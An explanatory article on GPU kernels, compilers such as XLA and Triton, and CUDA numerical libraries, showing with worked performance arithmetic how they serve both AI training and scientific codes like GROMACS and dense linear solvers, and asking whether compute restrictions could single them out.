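# GPU kernels, compilers and numerical libraries beyond machine learning, and whether AI restrictions could single them out

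## What are GPU kernels, compilers and numerical libraries?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that runs thousands of simple calculations at once. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but people now also use them to train AI models, forecast the weather and simulate the motion of molecules. The speed of all these jobs depends heavily on software that most users never see.

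A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU and carries out one operation, such as adding two lists of numbers or multiplying two matrices. A numerical library is a set of kernels that specialists have tuned and other programs can call. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions for a particular chip, and some compilers also generate kernels, so that nobody has to write them by hand. Much of this software belongs to CUDA, the platform for programming GPUs made by NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. NVIDIA lists its CUDA mathematics libraries, including cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and cuFFT for Fourier transforms, as tools for molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics, computational chemistry, medical imaging and seismic exploration. It lists its deep-learning libraries separately, though in practice the division is not strict.

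### One calculation, from Python to the chip

The line comes from OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview*, the documentation of XLA, an open-source compiler that began at Google. It is written in JAX, a Python library for array programs, and it multiplies a matrix *a* by a matrix *b*, multiplies the result by 0.125 and flips its sign. It contains nothing about threads, memory or the make of the chip.

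JAX passes it to XLA as a short list of elementary operations, such as matrix multiplication, addition and negation, drawn from a set of about a hundred. This list is an intermediate representation, a form that a program takes between source code and chip instructions. Compilers do much of their work on this form because an improvement there benefits every source language and every chip that the compiler supports.

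OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Emitters* describes three ways XLA can then handle each operation. It can call a finished kernel from a library such as cuBLAS, which also appears in NVIDIA's list for chemists and seismologists. It can pass the work to Triton, a language and compiler for writing GPU kernels in Python, which began as academic research at Harvard before OpenAI released it. Or it can use its own generators, which produce code for LLVM, a general compiler toolkit.

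In the example, XLA takes the Triton route. It produces a single kernel that converts *a* from 8-bit integers to 16-bit floating-point numbers, multiplies, scales and negates, working through the matrices in blocks of 64 by 64. The last stage is the back end, the part of a compiler that produces instructions for one family of chips. For NVIDIA's GPUs it emits PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. The lowest level consists of the chip's matrix instructions, which *tritonBLAS* (2025), a paper on a matrix library in Triton, refers to as wmma and mfma. Each instruction multiplies two small blocks of numbers together in one step.

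An engineer with a fluid simulation in C++ would enter this stack lower down. She doesn't need JAX or XLA and can call cuBLAS directly or write her own CUDA kernel. If she worked in Triton instead, she would give up some control. *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025) states that Triton hides threads and registers from the programmer, and that sometimes only a CUDA kernel reaches the highest speed.

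### Why memory sets the pace

When a program launches a kernel, the computer's main processor copies the data to the GPU, starts the kernel and waits. The GPU runs the kernel as a very large number of threads, each executing the same code on different data. Threads are grouped into thread blocks, and each block runs on one of the chip's multiprocessors. Data-centre GPUs have over 100 multiprocessors, according to *PEAK* (Tariq, Jangda and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tuning kernels with language models.

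A GPU can store a number in several kinds of memory. Global memory is large and off the chip, and all threads can access it. Shared memory is small, fast and on the chip, and only the threads of one block can access it. Registers are faster still, and each belongs to a single thread. The NVIDIA V100 that Davis (2025) used for his tests in *High Performance Matrix Multiplication* has 16 gigabytes of global memory and 64 kilobytes of shared memory per multiprocessor.

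Reading a number from global memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy of one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation on the chip. Those figures are for an old manufacturing process, so the ratio matters more than the exact values. Engineers have known for decades that memory access can limit performance, and William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for this in 1995. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) argues that memory is increasingly the main bottleneck for AI, partly because designers of AI chips have concentrated on peak arithmetic performance.

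A simple calculation, the roofline model, predicts which of the two will hold a kernel back. Count the operations that the kernel performs and the bytes that it moves to and from global memory. Operations divided by bytes is the kernel's arithmetic intensity, and

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers at Google DeepMind, applies this to NVIDIA's H100. The chip can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and can load 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second. To keep all the chip's arithmetic units busy, a kernel therefore has to perform about 298 operations for every byte it moves. Many kernels perform far fewer. A dot product, which multiplies two lists element by element and adds up the results, performs half an operation per byte in a 16-bit format, however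 long the lists are. On an H100 it could run at no more than about 1.7 × 10^12 operations a second, well under one per cent of the peak.

The formula does not depend on the purpose of the calculation, and Berkeley Lab's training slides state the same rule for any loop nest (a set of nested loops in a program). Language models can be limited by either arithmetic or data movement. Processing a prompt consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so arithmetic limits its speed. Generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time uses each of the model's weights once per token, and Patel and Singh explain that the arithmetic units then spend much of their time waiting for data.

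### Tiling, and the cost of one matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is the main exception among common operations because it can reuse each number many times. Programmers abbreviate the general form as GEMM, and *A Performance Model for Warp Specialization Kernels* (2025) describes it as a routine for both machine learning and scientific computation. Whether a kernel benefits from this reuse depends on how its programmer arranged the work.

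Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices, A and B, produces a matrix with 16.8 million entries. Each entry is the dot product of a row of A and a column of B, which takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,095 additions. For N by N matrices, the total is exactly 2N³ − N² operations, or about 1.37 × 10^11 here. A chip with a peak of 10^13 operations per second needs at least 13.7 milliseconds to do them.

Suppose the chip's memory delivers 10^12 bytes a second, close to the figure for a high-end gaming card, and each number takes 4 bytes. The obvious kernel launches one thread for each entry of C, and each thread loads the row of A and the column of B it needs from global memory. The 16.8 million threads load 8,192 numbers each, or about 550 gigabytes in total. This would take 0.55 seconds, forty times as long as the arithmetic. The total is so large because the kernel loads every row of A and every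 column of B 4,096 times, although A and B occupy only 67 megabytes each.

Tiling removes most of this memory traffic. The programmer or the compiler divides C into tiles of, say, 64 by 64 entries and assigns each tile to one thread block. The block copies a 64-by-64 tile of A and a matching tile of B into shared memory, 32 kilobytes in all. It multiplies them, adds the result to a running total in registers, and repeats this for each of the 64 pairs of tiles along the row. Each number loaded from global memory is now used for 64 entries of C instead of one. Traffic falls to about 8.6 gigabytes, which takes 8.6 milliseconds to transfer. Since a GPU can load one pair of tiles while it multiplies another, the 13.7 milliseconds of arithmetic are the limit again. With tiles half as wide, the transfer would take 17 milliseconds, still longer than the arithmetic.

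Production kernels repeat the scheme at smaller scales. Within a thread block, the work is divided among warps, which are groups of threads (32 on NVIDIA chips) that execute in lockstep. Each warp or thread has its own smaller tile in registers, and the smallest tile is the block that a single matrix instruction processes. The best tile sizes depend on the chip, the number format and the shape of the matrices, and cuBLAS switches between kernels according to matrix size. *tritonBLAS* estimates the running time of every possible arrangement on a given chip and uses the one it predicts will be fastest. Tariq and colleagues instead timed actual runs of the candidates, which took most of a six-hour session for one kernel on an NVIDIA A6000.

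Tariq and colleagues began with a simple six-line kernel and had a language model apply standard optimisations one after another. For 4096-by-4096 matrices on the A6000, the final kernel was about 10 times as fast as the first with 32-bit numbers and about 45 times as fast with 16-bit numbers. The 32-bit gain is smaller than the 40-fold gain estimated above, presumably because the chip's caches serve some of the repeated fetches. Nearly all of the 32-bit improvement came from the first few steps. In a test on matrices half as wide, the many later steps added about 10 per cent. The final 32-bit and 16-bit kernels each reached only about 90 per cent of the best speed that the team measured for cuBLAS.

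In the example, a kernel at 50 per cent of the chip's peak finishes in about 27 milliseconds, and one at 90 per cent in about 15. Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *Triton* (2019), Tillet, Kung and Cox measured both Triton and cuBLAS at over 90 per cent of peak on some matrix multiplications, while other deep learning compilers were mostly two to three times slower than Triton. Getting close to peak is harder on current chips. *How To Scale Your Model* gives 80 to 85 per cent as the usual figure for the H100 and its successor, the B200. If the number format is the same, the better kernel saves the same 12 milliseconds whether the two matrices hold the weights of a neural network or the state of a simulation.

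### Fusion

Tiling helps little when a kernel doesn't reuse data. For example, a kernel that takes the absolute value of every element in an array uses each number only once. Fusion helps in these cases by merging several operations into one kernel, so that the intermediate results are never written to global memory.

NVIDIA measured the effect of fusion in a simple case, summing the absolute values of an array on an RTX 4090 gaming card. Without fusion, one kernel reads the array and writes out the absolute values, and another reads those back and adds them up. Together they move 3 gigabytes and take 3.51 milliseconds. The fused kernel keeps each absolute value in a register and adds it to a running sum, so it moves only 1 gigabyte and finishes in 1.18 milliseconds. Memory ran at about 90 per cent of its theoretical bandwidth in both versions, so the whole gain came from moving less data.

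NVIDIA's engineers wrote that kernel by hand, but PyTorch, the most widely used framework for AI research, has a compiler that reached the same threefold speedup from a few lines of Python. The compiler is less predictable, however, because a small change in the program can silently prevent a fusion that the programmer was counting on. OpenXLA calls fusion XLA's single most important optimisation. A compiler might pass over even a library as good as cuBLAS because calling a finished library kernel often rules out fusing it with neighbouring operations. The Triton route in the earlier example avoided this by putting the scaling and the change of sign in the same kernel as the multiplication.

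The effects add up in more complicated operations. Attention, the step in which a language model weighs the earlier words of a text against each other, combines matrix multiplications with softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel*, Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues (2025) tiled the softmax and fused it with the multiplications so that the data stayed in fast memory. These changes, together with automatic tuning and changes to the surrounding server software, raised their kernel from 19.7 to 105.9 per cent of the best available performance.

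### Number formats and tensor cores

How many bytes a kernel moves also depends on how many bits each number takes up. A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, several for an exponent, which sets the range of sizes the format can represent, and the rest for a fraction, which sets its precision. With f fraction bits, rounding to the nearest representable number causes a relative error of at most 2^−(f+1).

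| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest relative rounding error | Size of a 4096 × 4096 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 11 | 52 | 1.1 × 10^−16 | 134 MB |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 67 MB |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 0.05% | 34 MB |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 0.4% | 34 MB |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 17 MB |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 12.5% | 17 MB |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. The largest number FP16 can hold is 65,504, while BF16 covers the same range as FP32 but rounds more coarsely. FP8 comes in two versions, one with more precision and one with more range. Neural networks tolerate errors that would spoil many simulations, but both can use methods that do most of a calculation in short formats and switch to longer ones where accuracy requires them.

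Short formats bring a further gain on chips with tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in hardware. According to course notes from the University of Washington, NVIDIA's A100 has 432 tensor cores, each of which multiplies an 8-by-4 block by a 4-by-8 block in every clock cycle. That is 512 operations per core per cycle, so at 1.41 billion cycles a second the chip can perform 312 trillion FP16 operations a second. The A6000 has a documented peak of 38.7 trillion operations a second in FP32 and 155 trillion in FP16, which largely explains why Tariq and colleagues gained so much more in FP16. Tensor cores can also do FP32 work, and the same team used them for it on an AMD MI200. Published peaks can be misleading. NVIDIA's BF16 figure for the H100 is double what the chip can do on ordinary matrices, because it assumes that half of the entries are zeros in a regular pattern.

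### Why anyone would restrict this work

The cost of training an AI model is roughly the number of chips times the hours they run times the hourly price per chip, and faster kernels reduce the hours. In *Automated GPU Kernel Fusion with XLA*, a 2019 talk at the EuroLLVM compiler conference, XLA's developers reported that the image classifier ResNet-50 trained 1.6 times as fast with their compiler, which means about 37 per cent less chip time. Several proposals to halt the development of the most capable AI systems would limit how much computing power a developer may use. They would also restrict research that cuts the cost of training, because a limit on computing power becomes less effective as developers get more training out of each chip-hour. Research on kernels and compilers cuts that cost, but the resulting software is also used in simulations that train no model.

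## How do GPU math libraries serve scientific computing?

Most scientists write the code specific to their problem and call a numerical library for standard mathematics such as matrix multiplication. On NVIDIA's chips, most of that mathematics comes from five libraries: cuBLAS, cuFFT, cuSPARSE, cuSOLVER and cuRAND. Which ones scientists in a given field need depends on the equations they solve.

### Five libraries and their users

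cuBLAS works on dense matrices, in which most entries differ from zero. Its name comes from the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms (BLAS), a standard set of routines that numerical analysts have used since the 1970s. GEMM is the most important of them. One scientific user is Trilinos, an open-source collection of more than 35 packages from which engineers build large simulations. Mayr, Heinlein and colleagues (2025), in *Trilinos*, describe how its packages hand their matrix work on each machine to a library named Kokkos Kernels, which can in turn call cuBLAS for dense matrices and cuSPARSE for sparse ones.

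Sparse matrices consist mostly of zeros. They arise whenever a scientist divides space into small cells that affect only their neighbours, as in models of heat, airflow or stress in a bridge. With a million cells, the matrix has 10^12 entries, but if each cell has six neighbours, only about seven million are nonzero. The cuSPARSE library works with only the nonzero entries and their positions.

cuFFT computes fast Fourier transforms (FFTs), which rewrite a list of values as a sum of waves. For N values the work grows as N log N, while the direct method needs N² operations. GROMACS, a widely used program for molecular dynamics, relies on it. According to GROMACS's *Installation guide*, a version for NVIDIA chips needs a GPU library for Fourier transforms if it is to compute long-range forces on the GPU, and cuFFT comes with the CUDA toolkit.

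NVIDIA describes cuSOLVER as a set of direct solvers for dense and sparse matrices. A direct solver breaks a matrix into simpler factors and reaches the answer in a fixed number of steps, while an iterative solver repeatedly improves a guess. cuSOLVER also finds eigenvalues, which quantum chemists use to calculate the energy levels of electrons. cuRAND generates random numbers for Monte Carlo programs, which simulate a huge number of random histories, such as the paths of neutrons through a reactor wall, and average the results.

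These libraries may not include a program's most time-consuming kernel. GROMACS's guide says that a tuned matrix library has no benefit for normal simulations, although NVIDIA lists molecular dynamics first among the fields that its math libraries serve.

### One step of a molecular dynamics simulation

A molecular dynamics program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. Each step typically covers about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds), so simulating one millisecond of a protein's motion takes about 10^12 steps. *Heterogeneous Parallelization and Acceleration of Molecular Dynamics Simulations in GROMACS* (2020) puts the computing time per step at a millisecond or less for well-optimised programs. At one millisecond per step, the simulation would take 32 years. In other fields, researchers can use a larger computer to solve a larger problem. Most users of molecular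 dynamics want to simulate a system of fixed size for longer, as *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) points out, so they need faster steps.

Forces between chemically bonded atoms take little computation because each atom has few bonds. The other forces act between all pairs of atoms. The van der Waals force fades within about a nanometre, so the program can ignore it beyond that distance. Electrical forces fade much more slowly. ENCCS's *Performant PME simulations*, a lesson from a Swedish supercomputing centre, explains that even a very large cut-off reduces the resulting error but does not remove it.

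GROMACS therefore uses a method called particle mesh Ewald (PME), which splits the electrical potential between two charges at distance r into two parts:

1/r = erfc(βr)/r + erf(βr)/r.

The function erfc falls from 1 to almost 0 as its argument grows, and erf is 1 − erfc. The first part is therefore negligible beyond a short distance, so the program can sum it over nearby pairs. The second part extends across the whole system but varies smoothly, so a grid of moderate size can represent it. The constant β sets how quickly the first part fades.

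On a recent NVIDIA GPU, one step can run as follows:

1. The CPU supplies a list of atom pairs that are close enough to matter. Atoms move so little that the program can reuse one list for dozens of steps.
2. The GPU computes the van der Waals force and the first part of the electrical force for each pair, with a kernel that GROMACS's developers wrote themselves.
3. Another kernel spreads each atom's charge over the nearest points of a three-dimensional grid.
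4. cuFFT transforms the grid into waves.
5. A small kernel multiplies each wave by a factor that turns charge into potential.
6. cuFFT transforms the result back.
7. A further kernel works out the force on each atom from the nearby grid points.
8. The GPU adds up all the forces and moves the atoms.

The GPU can work on the pairs in step 2 while it works on the grid in steps 3 to 7. Either processor can compute the bonded forces. *A Comparison of the Performance of the Molecular Dynamics Simulation Package GROMACS* (2024) dates full GPU support for all three kinds of force to the 2020 version.

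Step 2 is usually the heaviest. Water contains about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, so a sphere with a radius of one nanometre around an atom holds about 420 others. If the program counts each pair once, a system of 100,000 atoms has about 21 million pairs to compute in every step. NVIDIA's five libraries have no routine for this, but the kernel uses a method its developers compare to blocking in matrix multiplication. It sorts the atoms into small clusters and computes all pairs between two clusters together, so each position loaded from memory is used for several pairs. Some of the computed pairs are too far apart to matter, but the better use of the hardware more than makes up for the extra work.

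Programs differ more in where they run the Fourier transform. GROMACS can send steps 4 and 6 back to the CPU, which helps on older GPUs. In 2020 its developers observed that simulations use small grids, for which the makers of GPU libraries had not optimised, and that spreading one transform over several GPUs often brought no real benefit. NVIDIA now ships cuFFTMp, a multi-GPU version of cuFFT, and GROMACS supports it. *RBMD* (2024), which presents a competing program, tested the GPU package in the August 2023 release of LAMMPS, another large molecular dynamics program. That package ran the transform on the CPU, and particle data had to travel between the two processors at every step. With AMD's HIP platform, GROMACS uses the open-source library VkFFT by default. Its developers also recommend VkFFT for AMD chips in builds that use SYCL, a vendor-neutral programming standard, because it is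 generally faster than AMD's own rocFFT. GROMACS needs a good Fourier transform library, and cuFFT is one of several it can use.

Some simulations also use machine learning to calculate forces. The forces in step 2 come from simple formulas. Solving the quantum equations for the electrons at every step is more accurate, but far too slow for large systems. *Making Room for AI* (2026) describes a compromise in GROMACS that uses "deep potentials", neural networks that imitate the quantum result, on several GPUs. NVIDIA's scientific libraries now include cuEquivariance, which speeds up neural networks for molecular structures. Simulations that use deep potentials depend on neural-network kernels, which traditional simulations don't need.

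### Why matrix multiplication dominates a dense linear solve

Many problems require solving a system of n linear equations with n unknowns, written Ax = b. The school method uses the first equation to remove the first unknown from the equations below it, then does the same with the second equation and second unknown, and so on. LU factorisation uses this method and stores the remaining coefficients in a matrix U and the multiples it subtracted in a matrix L. If the rows of A are (2, 1) and (6, 8), the program subtracts three times the first row from the second. U then has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 5), L has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), and their product LU is A. Factorising an n × n matrix takes about (2/3)n³ operations.

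A program that removes one unknown at a time is slow on a GPU because each removal changes every entry in the rest of the matrix but does only two operations on each, a multiplication and a subtraction. In FP64, reading and writing an entry moves 16 bytes. The example chip from the first section does 10^13 operations and moves 10^12 bytes a second. If it reaches this peak in FP64, the arithmetic for n = 16,384 takes 0.29 seconds, but moving the data, about 23 terabytes, takes 23 seconds.

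Libraries therefore remove unknowns in blocks, for example 256 at a time:

1. Factor the panel, which is the leftmost 256 columns.
2. Use the result to compute the top 256 rows of U.
3. Multiply the lower part of the panel by these rows and subtract the product from the rest of the matrix.

The program then repeats this on the smaller matrix that remains, 64 times in all. Step 3 is a GEMM, and it now performs 512 operations on each entry between one read and one write. The traffic for these entries therefore falls to about 90 gigabytes, which takes 0.09 seconds to move, so arithmetic again limits the speed.

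With block size b, step 3 accounts for

1 − 1.5(b/n) + 0.5(b/n)²

of all operations. That is 97.7 per cent in this example. It would be 90.8 per cent for n = 4,096 and 99.4 per cent for n = 65,536, so the larger the system, the more the solver's speed depends on matrix multiplication.

Step 3's share of the running time is smaller because a GPU processes the panel inefficiently. The program has to handle the panel's columns one after another and search each for its largest entry to limit rounding errors. If steps 1 and 2 ran at a tenth of the speed of step 3, matrix multiplication would take 81 per cent of the time. Good implementations hide part of this delay by factoring the next panel while the GPU is still updating the rest of the matrix.

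### What a faster kernel does for the whole program

Suppose a kernel takes a share f of a program's running time and somebody makes it s times as fast. The rest of the program still takes 1 − f, and the kernel now takes f/s, so

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

By Amdahl's law, doubling a kernel's speed makes the whole program 1.82 times as fast if the kernel takes 90 per cent of the running time, and 1.18 times as fast if it takes 30 per cent.

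| Share of time, f | Example | Kernel 1.1 times as fast | Kernel twice as fast | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | | 1.09 | 1.82 | 10 |
| 0.81 | Matrix multiplication in the LU solve above | 1.08 | 1.68 | 5.2 |
| 0.75 | Short-range forces in GROMACS | 1.07 | 1.60 | 4 |
| 0.30 | | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | Everything else in GROMACS | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.33 |

The GROMACS rows are based on *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics Simulations using Fast Ewald Summation with Prolates* (2025), which reports that the program's load balancing often assigns about 75 per cent of the work to short-range forces. The Fourier transform is only part of the remaining quarter, so doubling cuFFT's speed would then speed up the simulation by a factor of less than 1.14.

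As GROMACS's developers made the force kernels faster, parts of the program that had once taken negligible time, such as moving the atoms, became bottlenecks. That was one reason for the long effort to tune nearly every part of the program and, later, to run whole time steps on the GPU.

The formula assumes that f is fixed, but in molecular dynamics it can change. If the cut-off distance and the grid spacing both grow by 10 per cent, the accuracy stays the same, but the electrical part of the pair calculation grows by a third and the grid has a quarter fewer points. GROMACS tunes this balance automatically in the first few thousand steps. The Prolates paper shifts the balance the other way. Its new long-range method needs far fewer grid points, so the program can shorten the cut-off and do less work on the pairs. The whole simulation runs two to three times as fast, although the formula with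 f = 0.25 allows a speed-up of at most 1.33 times. This gain came from new mathematics, and tuning the existing FFT kernel could not have matched it.

For AI-driven tuning, s depends on what the scientist was using before. A program that spends 90 per cent of its time in a simple matrix kernel would run 5.3 times as fast with the tenfold improvement that Tariq and colleagues' language model achieved. A program that already calls cuBLAS would slow down if it switched, because the improved kernel was still slower than cuBLAS. Better tuning may overtake the libraries, but dense kernels have little room left to improve. A library that already runs at 85 per cent of the chip's peak can become at most 1.18 times as fast, which would make the LU solve above 1.14 times as fast.

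The largest gains should go to programs that spend most of their time in a dense, regular kernel that no library offers and no specialist has tuned. GROMACS has a dense, regular kernel, but its developers have been tuning it for well over a decade. A research group with its own rarely optimised simulation code probably has more to gain.

### Sparse problems and the memory limit

Sparse calculations gain least because memory bandwidth limits their speed, as the roofline model from the first section shows. To multiply a sparse matrix by a vector, the program loads each non-zero entry (8 bytes in FP64) and its position (usually 4 bytes), multiplies the entry by one entry of the vector and adds the product to a total. That is two operations for at least 12 bytes loaded. Even with a perfect kernel, the example chip could not exceed 1.7 × 10^11 operations a second on this, or 1.7 per cent of its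 peak. Tiling doesn't help as it does in GEMM, because the calculation uses each matrix entry only once. The vector entries are also scattered through memory, which makes the loads less efficient.

The TOP500 project, which ranks supercomputers twice a year, publishes a measurement of both extremes. Its main benchmark, HPL, is a dense FP64 solve by LU factorisation. A second benchmark, HPCG, solves a sparse system with the conjugate gradient method, as insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) explains. That method improves a guess over many rounds, with a sparse matrix-vector product in each. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives these scores for June, in petaflops (10^15 operations a second):

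| System | Main processors | HPL | HPCG | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | CPUs | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | AMD GPUs | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (US) | AMD GPUs | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora (US) | Intel GPUs | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | CPUs | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| Alps (Switzerland) | NVIDIA GPUs | 435 | 3.7 | 0.8% |

Most of these machines run the sparse benchmark at about a hundredth of their dense speed. Fugaku has a third of Frontier's HPL score but beats it on HPCG, mainly because its processors have high memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. Tuning a sparse kernel's arithmetic instructions cannot close a gap this large, whether a person or a language model does it. Software can still help by using methods that need fewer rounds or by moving less data, for example by storing positions in fewer bits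 or renumbering the cells so that neighbours are close in memory. Real simulations fall somewhere between the two benchmarks, and a fluid model on an irregular mesh is usually much closer to HPCG.

### How many leading supercomputers use GPUs

On the latest TOP500 list, published on 16 November 2026, 291 of the 500 systems (58.2 per cent) have accelerators, up from about 275 in June (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026). Nearly all accelerators on the list are GPUs. Eight of the ten fastest machines use them, and the other two, LineShine and Fugaku, run on CPUs alone. The top ten did not change between June and November (TOP500, 2026).

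Accelerated machines are also larger on average. The Next Platform (2025) calculated that they held 86.2 per cent of the list's combined performance in November 2025. NVIDIA's GPUs provided 51.3 per cent of the accelerated part, AMD's 37.8 per cent and Intel's 10.9 per cent. The accelerated share has probably fallen since then, because LineShine has joined the list and supplies about 11 per cent of the November 2026 total. LineShine reaches 52 billion operations a second per watt on HPL, not far behind El Capitan's 61. A country that cannot buy leading GPUs can evidently still build a first-rate machine for dense scientific work.

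Vendors' own counts can mislead. NVIDIA advertised that its technology runs 81 per cent of the systems on the June list, but that figure counts its network equipment, which connects 376 of them. Only 276 of the 500 systems had an accelerator from any vendor.

The list also covers a shrinking part of the world's computing. It includes only machines whose owners submit a score, and 27 systems were new in November, the fewest since the project began in 1993. Tom's Hardware attributes the low number to AI, since most new hardware now goes to commercial data centres that never appear in the ranking.

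### One source code for several vendors

The GPUs in these machines come from three manufacturers, each with its own preferred programming platform. A kernel written in CUDA doesn't run on Frontier. Mayr and colleagues count four preferred programming models for GPUs and one for CPUs among the top ten systems of November 2025.

Trilinos deals with this through Kokkos, a C++ programming layer that began as one of its packages and became an independent project. A programmer writes a loop once and marks it as parallel_for if its iterations are independent, parallel_reduce if it combines results into a single value, or parallel_scan if it computes running totals. The code also names an execution space, where the loop runs, and a memory space, where its data is stored. For example, a programmer writes a dot product as a parallel_reduce over the two lists, and Kokkos runs it with GPU threads on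 an NVIDIA or AMD chip and with ordinary threads on a CPU.

Kokkos also picks a suitable data layout for each chip without changing the programmer's loop. A CPU thread works fastest when the numbers it needs next lie side by side in memory, so a matrix should usually be stored row by row. On a GPU, neighbouring threads each handle their own row and read the same column at the same moment, so column-by-column storage is better.

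For standard operations, Kokkos Kernels can call the chip maker's library: cuBLAS or cuSPARSE on NVIDIA, rocBLAS or rocSPARSE on AMD, and MKL on Intel. Trilinos uses Kokkos Kernels, so its users can benefit from a faster cuBLAS without writing any CUDA.

This portability took years of work. Epetra, the older foundation of Trilinos, could not run on accelerators or handle more than about two billion unknowns. The Trilinos developers wrote successors to many of the packages that depended on it and removed the old ones from the main repository by the end of 2025. The GROMACS developers instead maintain separate versions of their GPU code, and recommend CUDA for NVIDIA chips and SYCL for Intel and AMD chips. Their newer HIP version supported only the main pair kernels in the 2025 release and reached full GPU support in 2026.

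### What AI took from scientific libraries

AI developers inherited much of their method from this older work. Jack Dongarra and colleagues specified GEMM as a standard routine in 1990, when processors had become much faster than their memory. They intended for an expert to tune this one routine for each machine, and for solvers such as LU to spend most of their time inside it. Today cuBLAS implements GEMM for both neural networks and simulations.

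Automatic tuning has a similar history. In the late 1990s, the University of Tennessee's ATLAS project timed many versions of a matrix kernel on the user's computer and kept the fastest. FFTW, a Fourier transform library from MIT that GROMACS still recommends for CPUs, includes small routines for many instruction sets and picks the fastest one available when it runs. The kernel searches of *tritonBLAS* and of Tariq and colleagues continue this approach.

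Scientific programmers also influenced the hardware and the programming languages. NVIDIA and the GROMACS team developed a feature together that lets an urgent kernel run ahead of one already running on the GPU, so that one chip doesn't keep the others waiting for its results. NVIDIA built it into the hardware and made it available to any program through CUDA. The array type in Kokkos inspired mdspan, which has been part of standard C++ since 2023.

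## Do compilers built for machine learning work for other programs?

AI developers took many of their methods from scientific libraries, and scientific programs now use some software built for AI. Engineers built Triton and XLA for neural networks, but both compilers work on arrays of numbers, which can hold temperatures or probabilities as well as a language model's weights. They suit other programs best when the calculation is dense and regular, and do worse when the amount of work varies from one element to the next, as it does in most sparse problems.

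### From a Python kernel to chip code in Triton

A Triton programmer writes code for what one thread block does to a tile of numbers, rather than for what one thread does as in CUDA, and the compiler divides the block's work among its threads.

A kernel that adds two lists, X and Y, of a million numbers each takes about half a dozen lines of Python. In this example, the programmer chooses a tile of 512 numbers. Each running copy of the kernel looks up its own number p, computes the positions 512p to 512p + 511, loads those entries of X and Y, adds the two tiles and stores the result. The GPU runs 1,954 copies. The last one has 64 numbers left to add, so the kernel also computes a mask, a tile of true-or-false values that disables the 448 positions beyond the end of the list.

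When OpenAI released Triton, it published the chip code that the compiler produced for such a kernel. Each of the block's 128 threads loads four neighbouring numbers from X with one instruction and four from Y with another, does four additions, and writes the four sums with a single store. The programmer writes none of this in the Python code. Grouping neighbouring loads, known as memory coalescing, makes full use of the wide connection to global memory, and in CUDA the programmer has to arrange it by hand. Triton also manages shared memory and the scheduling inside each block. For a matrix multiplication, it copies the tiles into shared memory automatically, and OpenAI reported peak performance from about 25 lines of Python. The programmer still chooses the tile size and divides the work between blocks.

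*Xe-Forge* (2026), a paper on tuning Triton kernels for Intel's GPUs, and Guan (2026) give the stages of the current compiler:

1. Triton translates the Python function into Triton-IR, an intermediate representation in which one operation acts on a whole tile.
2. It converts this into a second form, TTGIR, which also records which threads hold which elements of each tile.
3. It converts that into the intermediate representation of LLVM, where operations act on single numbers or short groups of them.
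4. The back end emits PTX for NVIDIA's chips or AMDGCN, the equivalent for AMD's.

Some optimisations are easy while the program still consists of tile operations but hard once it has become a long list of single additions. In an example from Tillet and colleagues, a program transposes a tile (swaps its rows and columns) twice, and the compiler can delete both steps. Their compiler could also load the next tile of a loop while the chip was still working on the current one.

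Tiles also impose limits, because the compiler needs the shape of every tile before it can produce code and a kernel cannot branch on a single element. Suppose a kernel should add 1 to a number where x is below 5 and subtract 1 elsewhere. In Triton's original design, both instructions run on the whole tile, and each has a mask that determines where it takes effect. CUDA has a milder version of this problem within each warp, but a warp can skip a branch that none of its threads take. The waste is trivial for one addition but serious if the branch is long and only a few elements need it.

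### How XLA traces a program and fuses its operations

XLA starts from a whole array program, which usually comes from JAX. JAX traces the user's Python function, which means it runs the function once with placeholder arrays that have a shape and a number format but no values, and records every operation. XLA receives this record in a form named HLO, simplifies the algebra, chooses how to lay out each array in memory, and selects groups of operations to fuse into single kernels.

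None of these steps requires a neural network. To simulate heat flowing along a rod, a program can divide the rod into cells and update the temperature u of each cell i by

new u[i] = u[i] + c × (u[i−1] + u[i+1] − 2u[i]).

Written with whole arrays, this takes seven operations: two shifts, a sum, a doubling, a subtraction, a multiplication by c and a final addition. If each ran as its own kernel, they would read or write a full array 17 times in total. For a billion cells in FP64 that is 136 gigabytes, which takes 0.136 seconds on the example chip from the first section. A kernel that fuses all seven reads u once and writes the result once, which takes 0.016 seconds. An experienced C++ programmer would write the single loop anyway, but with XLA a scientist can get something close to it from short array code in Python.

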